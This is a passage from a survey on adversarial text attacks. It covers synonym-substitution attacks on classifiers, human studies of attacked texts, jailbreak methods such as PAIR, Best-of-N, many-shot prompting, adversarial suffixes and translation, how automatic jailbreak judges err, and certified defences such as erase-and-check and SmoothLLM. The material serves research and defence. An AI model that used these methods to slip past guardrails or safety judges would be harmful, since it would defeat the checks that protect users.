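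*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word it replaces from BERT, which suggests the substitutes. This gives BERT more freedom but also lets it propose "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE filters the suggestions by sentence similarity and part of speech. BAE can also insert new words. On IMDB, replacement alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85% to 46%, while TextFooler reduced it to 32%. Replacement and insertion together reduced it to 16%. The classifier labeled one altered review, "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", as negative.

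### What TextAttack standardised

By 2020 each new attack came with its own software, test texts and target models. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 16 attacks from shared parts in a single open-source library. Every attack consists of a goal function, which defines success; a transformation, which proposes changes; a set of constraints, which reject some of them; and a search method. A researcher can replace one part and keep the other three. The next table divides the five attacks described above into roughly these parts. All five have the same goal, a wrong label.

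| Attack | Source of changes | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Word vectors | Fit with nearby words; limit on words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | Part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by deletion |
| PWWS | WordNet and names | Same type of name | Greedy, ranked by saliency and best replacement |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, with the word visible | No opposites; sentence similarity; limit on words changed | Greedy, ranked by masking |
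| BAE | BERT, with the word hidden or a new word inserted | Part of speech for replacements; sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by deletion |

Rebuilding the attacks also showed how much published results depended on details. TextFooler's reported success rate against BERT on IMDB was 85.0%, while the library's version reached 100% on a sample of 100 reviews. The genetic attack's success rate against an LSTM fell from the reported 97.0% to 73.0% because the library used a variant with stricter language checks.

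Separating the parts let Yoo and colleagues vary the search while holding the permitted changes constant. They compared three sources of synonyms: counter-fitted word vectors, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
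|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy over all words at each step | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Particle swarm search is another population method, in which altered texts borrow changes from the best versions found so far. Switching the search method changed the success rate by 17 to 24 points within a column. Switching the source of synonyms raised the rate for the same greedy search from 39.5% to 93.2%. The three columns also use somewhat different similarity filters, so the synonym lists may not explain the whole difference.

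Stricter filters also lower the success rate. TextFooler's results on Yelp amount to a success rate of about 93%, while the closest match in the table, which also takes synonyms from word vectors and ranks words by deletion, reached 33.7%. Yoo and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.9, whereas Jin and colleagues required 0.7 for TextFooler.

TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack similarly came from looser filters. Jin and colleagues compared their 99.7% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB with the 97.0% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported for the genetic attack. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested both searches under TextFooler's filters, against BERT on MR, and the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search. According to the same paper, those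 filters often let through changes of meaning. TextFooler's search was much more efficient, however, needing 77 queries per text compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

The success rate of a synonym attack therefore depends on the classifier, the permitted changes and the search. If a defence lowers the rate, readers need to know that the permitted changes and the search stayed the same. Comparisons will probably still need this care, because researchers keep recombining parts of earlier attacks. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) uses counter-fitted synonyms against models that process images and text together, and uses BERT-Attack's method for words without a counter-fitted vector. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again uses a genetic algorithm.

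### A few telling words

Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that classifiers tend to judge a long text by only a few of its words. The MR experiment supports this, because the same number of edits did far less damage when the words were chosen at random. Some examples from Ren and colleagues also support it. One reviewer called a film "funny as hell", and an LSTM labeled the review positive with 96.72% confidence. After PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", the LSTM labeled it negative with 74.78% confidence, although the review still called the film one of the studio's best and "highly recommended" it.

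Human readers also pay special attention to words like "superb", so it is reasonable for a classifier to rely on them, but it errs when it gives a synonym a very different weight. A classifier learns from its training texts which words tend to appear with which label, and a less common synonym may have appeared too rarely for it to learn this, or with a different mix of labels.

Two results don't fit the idea that only a few words matter. Li, Ma and colleagues tested their attack on judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they reversed the attack's order to start with the least important words, accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, compared with 7.9% when the most important words came first. BAE could also change predicted labels by inserting words without replacing any of the original ones. Many small changes to minor words can evidently add up, so protecting a short list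 of key words would not be enough.

### From synonyms to rewritten requests

Rewording also works against aligned chat models, but a jailbreaker has much more freedom than TextFooler. They can rewrite the whole request without being limited to a list of synonyms. The new prompt doesn't have to pass a sentence-similarity filter either, because only the answer has to fulfill the original request.

The ranking step is harder to carry over to jailbreaks. TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's probability, but a chat service usually returns only text, from which the attacker can tell whether the model refused. *LBA* (2026) addresses a similar restriction by attacking a classifier with synonyms when the attacker sees only the final label and can make few queries. A search without probabilities is therefore less efficient but still possible.

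Guardrails are closer to the original setting, but even here the attacker can rewrite whole sentences. Some indirect evidence suggests that this works better than substituting synonyms. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), paraphrasing sentences with a small language model lowered an AI-text detector's accuracy more than replacing words with random WordNet synonyms did. Neither method searched for the detector's weak points, and detecting AI authorship is a different task from detecting harm.

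A developer defending against synonym attacks can list the permitted replacements for each word and train the classifier on them. No such list exists for all the ways of rewording a request, so a developer who trains on known rewordings has to hope that the model will also recognise new ones.

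## What human readers made of attacked texts and jailbroken answers

Synonym attacks rely on similarity scores to check that the original label still fits the altered text. When researchers asked people to judge the texts instead, many published successes looked doubtful. Jailbreak researchers later had the same problem with answers that contained no refusal and nothing useful.

### From TextFooler's own check to a stricter one

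TextFooler's developers showed human judges 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered pairs from an inference task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Two native English speakers completed each task. People gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. They rated the altered texts' similarity to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs.

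Morris and colleagues objected to asking people how similar two texts are, because sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when the one changed word alters the meaning. They instead asked crowd workers whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

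Meaning is one of four constraints the paper proposes, and which ones apply depends on the attacker's situation. The paper illustrates the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Meaning:** "summer's day" may not become "winter's day".
- **Grammar:** "compare" may not become "compares".
- **Overlap:** the attacker may change only so many characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
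- **Non-suspicion:** readers should not suspect an alteration, as they might if the line began "Am I gonna".

A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. Readers shown a shuffled mix of original and TextFooler-altered reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used reader surveys to reset TextFooler's filters. They set the minimum word similarity to 0.9 based on readers' ratings of word pairs. Other readers rated texts made with five limits on sentence similarity, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The new version also rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error, but it kept the same search method.

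| Collection | Meaning rating, old filters | Meaning rating, new filters | Success against BERT, old filters | Success against BERT, new filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Success also fell by more than 80 percentage points on two inference datasets. Most of the drop came from the word filter. Removing that filter raised the success rate on MR to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

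The new rates probably underestimate how often BERT can be wrong, because a limit of 0.9 also excludes words that would have been good replacements in a particular sentence. But the errors that remain are hard to dispute. For example, BERT changed its label for one review from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of these surveys. The researchers ran nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 adults to read the results. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They labeled each one positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

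| Attack | Type | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Evolutionary | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Greedy | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | Evolutionary | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | Greedy | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | Evolutionary | 63.5% | 68.5% |
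| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All altered texts | | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| Original texts | | 88.78% | 21.43% |

Readers mislabeled 28% of the altered texts, but they also mislabeled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. Results for the first four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from those for original texts. For BAE and CLARE, readers' labels were little more accurate than a coin toss. Both attacks take their replacements from a language model, which may suggest a word's opposite instead of a synonym. Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than most, so a smooth sentence is poor evidence that an attack is valid.

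TextFooler passed this test but failed the one set by Morris and colleagues because readers were asked different questions. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly positive. The label is the more relevant test here, because a classifier errs whenever it gets the label wrong. By that test, most of TextFooler's successes were real errors. The finding may not extend to other tasks or longer texts, since Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment, on texts of up to 50 words.

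### Attackers who don't need natural text

Some attackers have no reason to care whether a text looks natural. Morris and colleagues give the example of pirated documents, whose readers know the file has been altered and don't mind as long as they can read it. Fake news and phishing emails, by contrast, have to convince their readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the threat model.

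Bad grammar does not always reveal an attack either. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) collected mistakes from essays by learners of English and searched for those that most harmed a classifier. A greedy search changed BERT's label for 33.5% of the film-review sentences it tried, compared with 4.7% with random errors. Some of the "errors" were synonyms from WordNet, so a few sentences may have changed meaning.

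The 60% suspicion rate therefore matters only to some attackers. Changing a text's meaning is a more serious flaw in an attack, because a spammer gains nothing from an advertisement that no longer describes the product.

### Answers with nothing in them

A jailbreak works only if the answer still makes sense. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The evidence for that claim included the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. They repeated the experiment, read the full answers and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

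Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that the major models refuse and that have checkable answers. A language model acts as the judge and scores each answer as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an answer doesn't refuse and gets 0.75 for being specific but only 0.25 for being convincing, it scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does cheerful nonsense.

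The test of this judge against others used 1,361 answers from four models, each rated by five people. The table shows how far each automatic judge was from the human score on average, and how well its ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, comes with its own judge.

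| Automatic judge | Average error | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a specially trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search overrated the answers by nearly half the scale and tended to rank the worse jailbreaks first. Souly and colleagues explain this with two experiments on 37 jailbreaks. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to requests for a model without refusal training, and in the other, to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither experiment called for refusals, so any worse answers had to come from the jailbreak itself. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

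### The jailbreak tax

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and checking instructions for a weapon takes an expert. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own refusals. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The loss is

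jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

where normal accuracy is that of the model without the added refusals. The second accuracy counts only the cases in which the jailbreak got an answer, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy lost when it is jailbroken, reached 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, but in one experiment PAIR's tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any jailbreak was 26%. The tax was no lower for larger models, and a jailbreak's success rate did not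 predict its tax.

PAIR's result is puzzling because Souly and colleagues had ranked it among the few jailbreaks that got useful answers. There are two likely reasons for the difference. The first is that PAIR rewrites the request. Some rewording makes little difference to a request for general advice, but losing one detail may change a maths problem completely. However, in one version of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged. The second is that StrongREJECT gives higher scores to convincing answers, and a judge can be convinced by an incorrect answer.

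### How far to trust an automatic judge

Experiments with thousands of answers still need automatic judges, and a good judge can come close to human judgments on ordinary samples. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92% of 100 answers, compared with 62% for a keyword check. GPT-4 flagged 4.8% of the harmless answers, and the keyword check flagged 53.2%. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human evaluators called 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, though opposite errors may cancel out in these totals.

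Automatic judges agree with humans much less on harder samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found them barely better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged every answer in this sample as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore applies to disputed answers and is compatible with 92% agreement on an ordinary sample. The human labels also recorded only whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful.

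False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful. After 1,000 independent harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, benefits from these false alarms. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest after.

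Automatic judges can also miss successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 answers. The share they counted as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, the smallest Llama judge found no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the answers because most were clear refusals. Small judges tended to mistake harmful content inside a story for evasion. On the first set, human annotators found more compliance than the reference judge, 27.1% compared with 16.5%.

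Errors of this kind can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models. If the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model's answers, the measured rate is 46%. If the values are 0.90 and 0.30 on the second model's answers, it is 60%. The second model looks less safe, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

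Newer judges can still be unreliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates for the same models that differed by about 30%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that wrappers that left an answer's content intact misled every general-purpose model used as a judge, but not a dedicated classifier. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an answer as a jailbreak only if four of five models from different companies agree that it is harmful. This removes many borderline cases, but not mistakes that the models share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of request but were usually wrong.

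### A lower count is not a safe model

Loose automatic checks inflated success rates in both fields. Correcting the rates gives a better estimate of what one attack achieves, but is much less informative about what a determined attacker could achieve by other means. Morris and colleagues tested BERT only against synonym swaps, so their results don't show how it would fare against careful paraphrases. For the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested, no single method averaged more than 0.74 on any of three models. Picking the best method for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Taking the highest of many scores also favors answers that the judge, StrongREJECT, scored too high, but its average score for harmless answers was only 0.04.

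Even an unaltered request may succeed if the user repeats it. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88% with a similar judge. Some of the requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% overstates the danger. Even so, repetition can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success.

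*Escaping Alignment* (2026) is the clearest case of a low rate of unsafe answers offering little protection. It collected 30,000 answers from a small Qwen model for each of 400 harmful requests. One judge rated 4.4% of the answers unsafe, and a stricter one only 0.3%. Yet even under the stricter judge, all but two of the requests drew at least one unsafe answer. With so many attempts, false alarms could explain some of these successes, but 377 requests still succeeded when both judges had to agree.

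## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

When an attacker can try thousands of inputs, even a very low failure rate leaves some that work. A proof that no permitted input changes the outcome would rule these out, and it wouldn't depend on whether the testers used a strong enough attack. It would also avoid the need to test every permitted input, which is impractical even for short texts. In the word lists of Jia and colleagues, each word has up to eight alternatives. If ten words have eight alternatives each, the text has 9¹⁰ possible versions, about 3.5 billion, and a classifier that handled a thousand per second would need 40 days to check them all.

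An attack searches only a small part of such a set, so it can miss versions that fool the classifier. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using sentences short enough for a program to test every version. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. "You've seen them a million times" has 2,951 such versions, and the sentence with the most had about 1.4 million. A classifier trained on HotFlip's attacks kept 74.9% accuracy when HotFlip attacked it again, but it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. The gap was much smaller in a test with synonyms (76.8% against 74.6%), where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions.

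### A box around each word

Both papers adapted interval bound propagation, a method from research on image classifiers. It calculates lower and upper bounds on each number inside the network that hold for every permitted text, instead of following individual texts through the network.

Suppose a simple classifier represents each word by two numbers, a and b. It adds up 2a − b over all the words and labels the text positive if the total is above 0. The text is "great film", and the attacker may replace "great" with "good" or "fine" and "film" with "movie" or "picture". All the numbers are invented.

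| Word | a | b | 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| fine | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Worst corner of the first box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| picture | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Worst corner of the second box | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The original text scores 1.6. For the first word, a lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.5, so all three words fit in a rectangular box. The score is lowest at the corner with the smallest a and the largest b. Adding the lowest scores from the two boxes gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is still above 0. The classifier must therefore label all nine versions positive, and there is no need to test them individually.

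The first corner doesn't belong to any real word, which makes the bound pessimistic. The lowest-scoring real version, "good picture", scores 0.5. If the classifier required a total above 0.4, all nine versions would still pass, but the proof using the box would fail. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists.

Boxes also work for neural networks, where later layers combine the words in more complicated ways. Taking the worst real word at each position, without boxes, would work for a classifier this simple but not for a neural network. Most layers compute weighted sums. To find the lowest possible sum, the method takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight, as in the example. If a layer multiplies two numbers, the method tries all four combinations of their ends. It continues through the layers until it has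 bounds on the final scores. The method certifies the text if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other.

Each layer adds some pessimism, and for a network with ordinary training the final bounds are nearly useless. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of film reviews for such a network. They therefore trained the network to have tight bounds, by minimising

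(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest loss the bounds allow,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the worst case. Training began with tiny boxes and slowly enlarged them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start cost five points of certified accuracy, which is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly with a proof.

The best network reached 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB. The genetic attack lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions must lie between those two figures. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data instead gave 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them with the genetic attack took more than three hours. The main drawback was that accuracy on ordinary text fell from 89% to 81%.

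A box around every word allows the attacker to change all the words at once, so it greatly overestimates what an attacker limited to three typos can do. Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape. Its corners are the texts with a single typo, and tripling its size makes it large enough to contain every text with three typos. The resulting classifier was 73.1% accurate both under the HotFlip attack and in an exhaustive test of every version. On clean sentences it was 74.2% accurate, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training.

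Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler kind of proof, which requires the classifier to treat all similar words as the same word. But chains of similar words connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that merged them could not tell a positive film review from a negative one.

Interval bounds have worked only for fairly shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried them on BERT and got no usable result, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers.

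### Votes over random copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many random variations of a text, has an ordinary classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. If an attacker's edit can affect only a limited share of the variations, it can't overturn a large enough majority.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, made the variations by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of related words, usually 100 of them. Two synonyms have overlapping sets. If the sets share 98 of their 100 words, swapping one synonym for the other can shift at most 2% of the votes. For several swaps, the limit is

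largest shift in votes = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

where each q is the shared fraction for one of the R swapped words. Five swaps with q = 0.98 can shift at most 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of the votes. A review with 70% of its votes for "positive" would keep at least 60.4% and is certified. Fifty such swaps could shift 64%, and not even a unanimous vote would be safe. In practice, many synonyms share exactly the same set, and swapping those shifts no votes.

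Ye and colleagues' method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT. It certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, whereas TextFooler had cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, where the researchers used a simpler network, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, though this was higher than the 14.00% achieved with interval bounds.

The size of the sets has to be a compromise. With that simpler network on IMDB, sets of 20 words gave 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy. Sets of 100 gave 88.09% clean and 81.16% certified accuracy. With sets of 1,000, so many unrelated words entered the copies that clean accuracy fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy to 65.13%. *Causal Intervention* also found that SAFER's clean accuracy dropped from 96% to 82% as its robustness rose.

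These synonym guarantees all assume that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that attackers don't have to keep to a list and may use misspellings or BERT's suggestions instead. Their method, RanMASK, makes copies of a text, hides random words in each, and has a classifier label what is left. The guarantee holds only if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of words, but those words can be replaced with anything.

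Suppose a text has 50 words and each copy leaves 5 of them visible. If the attacker has altered d words, the share of copies that hide all of them is

C(50 − d, 5) / C(50, 5),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. These copies are identical to copies of the original text, so their labels can't change. The attacker can influence only the rest.

| Altered words | Copies that hide all of them | Votes the attacker may influence | Lowest vote if the original vote was unanimous |
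|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

If two words are altered, a text that had 95% of the votes for the correct label keeps at least 76%, so the label is certified. If ten are altered, even a unanimous vote might fall to 31%. The classifier may well survive ten changes in practice, since a few visible altered words often aren't enough to fool it, but this argument can't prove that. For a text of this length at this masking rate, the argument can certify a label against at most six altered words.

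Zeng and colleagues tightened the bound by accounting for copies that already had the wrong label, since an attacker gains nothing by changing them. Their bound on the lost votes is β × Δ, where Δ is the share of copies that show at least one altered word and β is the share of those copies that originally had the correct label. They estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker would target telling words such as "superb". Copies that show those words are probably labeled correctly more often than average, so the true β may be higher than the estimate. Setting β to 1 would give a strict bound but certify robustness to fewer altered words. The votes come from a sample of 5,000 copies, so the results hold with 95% confidence.

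When Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words in AG's News items, they could certify at least half of the items against any change to five words. Clean accuracy was 91.1%, about five points below the best setting. For short film reviews, they could certify half against changes to two words at most, and doing so lowered clean accuracy by about nine points or more. Hiding 90% of the words in the reviews reduced accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing, because the few words that express a reviewer's opinion were usually among those hidden.

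The film-review result also shows that a guarantee can cover too much. A classifier certified against any two-word change must keep a review's label even if "good" becomes "bad". Certificates based on a synonym list avoid this problem as long as the list is sound, an assumption that Zeng and colleagues set out to drop. The problem is smaller for topic labels, because a news item about football is still about football after almost any two-word change.

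A certificate for substitutions does not cover the insertion of even a single word, because an insertion moves every later word to a new position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) therefore deletes random words instead of masking them, which guarantees robustness against any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, all r altered words disappear from a copy with probability 0.9ʳ. This probability is 0.53 for six words and 0.48 for seven, so six edits is again the most that a unanimous vote can certify, however long the text is.

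| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

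The spam filter was certified against six edits, the maximum, on at least half the emails and lost almost no accuracy. In one real attack, CLARE inserted two words into a spam message certified against up to three edits, so the certificate covered the attack. Six edits are still very few in a 228-word email, and the guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who rewrites a paragraph.

Later researchers reused masking in other settings. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) had a language model fill in the hidden words before classification. *RobustMask* (2025) applied masking to models that rank documents, where an attacker alters a document to move it up or down the list. The guarantee still covers only a limited number of altered words.

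### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proved a guarantee for harmful requests with extra tokens attached. Attackers can find suffixes, often gibberish, that make a chat model comply or a guardrail miss the request. The paper protects the guardrail with a procedure called erase-and-check.

Let P be a harmful request that the guardrail flags when it stands alone, and let α be a suffix of at most d tokens. The defender receives P + α and doesn't know where P ends. The procedure runs the guardrail on the whole input and on every version made by removing the last 1 to d tokens. It flags the input if the guardrail flags any of these versions. One of them is P, which the guardrail flags by assumption, so the procedure flags P + α whatever α contains and however the attacker found it.

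For a set of harmful requests, this means

share of attacked requests flagged ≥ share of bare requests flagged.

A developer can compute the right-hand side without running any attack. Kumar and colleagues tested two guardrails on requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, which they instructed to act as a classifier, flagged 92% of the bare requests. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These rates are also the certified detection rates.

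Random copies and a majority vote would give a weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues show that if most of the shortened versions had to look harmful, the procedure could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, and often fewer. Erase-and-check can act on a single flagged version because it protects only against harmful requests passing as harmless, and few users would try to make an innocent request look harmful.

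The same argument covers tokens inserted elsewhere, provided the procedure tries every possible removal. The number of checks then depends heavily on where the attacker may insert them. The table assumes an input of 50 tokens in total.

| Extra tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 in any positions | 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 |
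| Up to 20 in any positions | about 114 trillion |

In the third row, the procedure checks the full input, the 50 versions with one token removed, the 1,225 with two removed and the 19,600 with three removed. With DistilBERT, checking removals of up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, though the prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens like this, so the rows that need fewer checks covered the attacks they were worried about. They also tested faster methods that check only some of the removals. One detected more than 90% of attacked requests while checking 30% of the shortened versions, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the version that leaves P.

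More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the guardrail wrongly flagged one in 500 harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm for about 4% of harmless prompts, and 20,876 checks for nearly all. Real errors aren't independent, but Llama 2 did get worse as the number of checks grew. DistilBERT still labeled more than 98% of safe prompts correctly, probably because its training data included fragments of safe prompts. With a suffix limit of 20 tokens, Llama 2 labeled 97% of them correctly.

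The safe prompts were an easy test. ChatGPT wrote them, and they covered topics such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. A deployed guardrail also has to handle worried parents' questions about poisons, and innocent questions that might look harmful once a few words are deleted. Without false-alarm rates for such prompts, the certified detection rate means little, since a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100%.

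### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (2023) protects the chat model instead of a guardrail. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and has the chat model answer every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the user receives an answer that matches the majority verdict.

The defence relies on a weakness of automatically found suffixes. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut its success rate to less than a tenth. *SmoothLLM* turned this observation into an assumption, that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The probability that the defence works then follows from simple counting. For an odd number of copies N, it is

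Σ C(N, t) × sᵗ × (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2,

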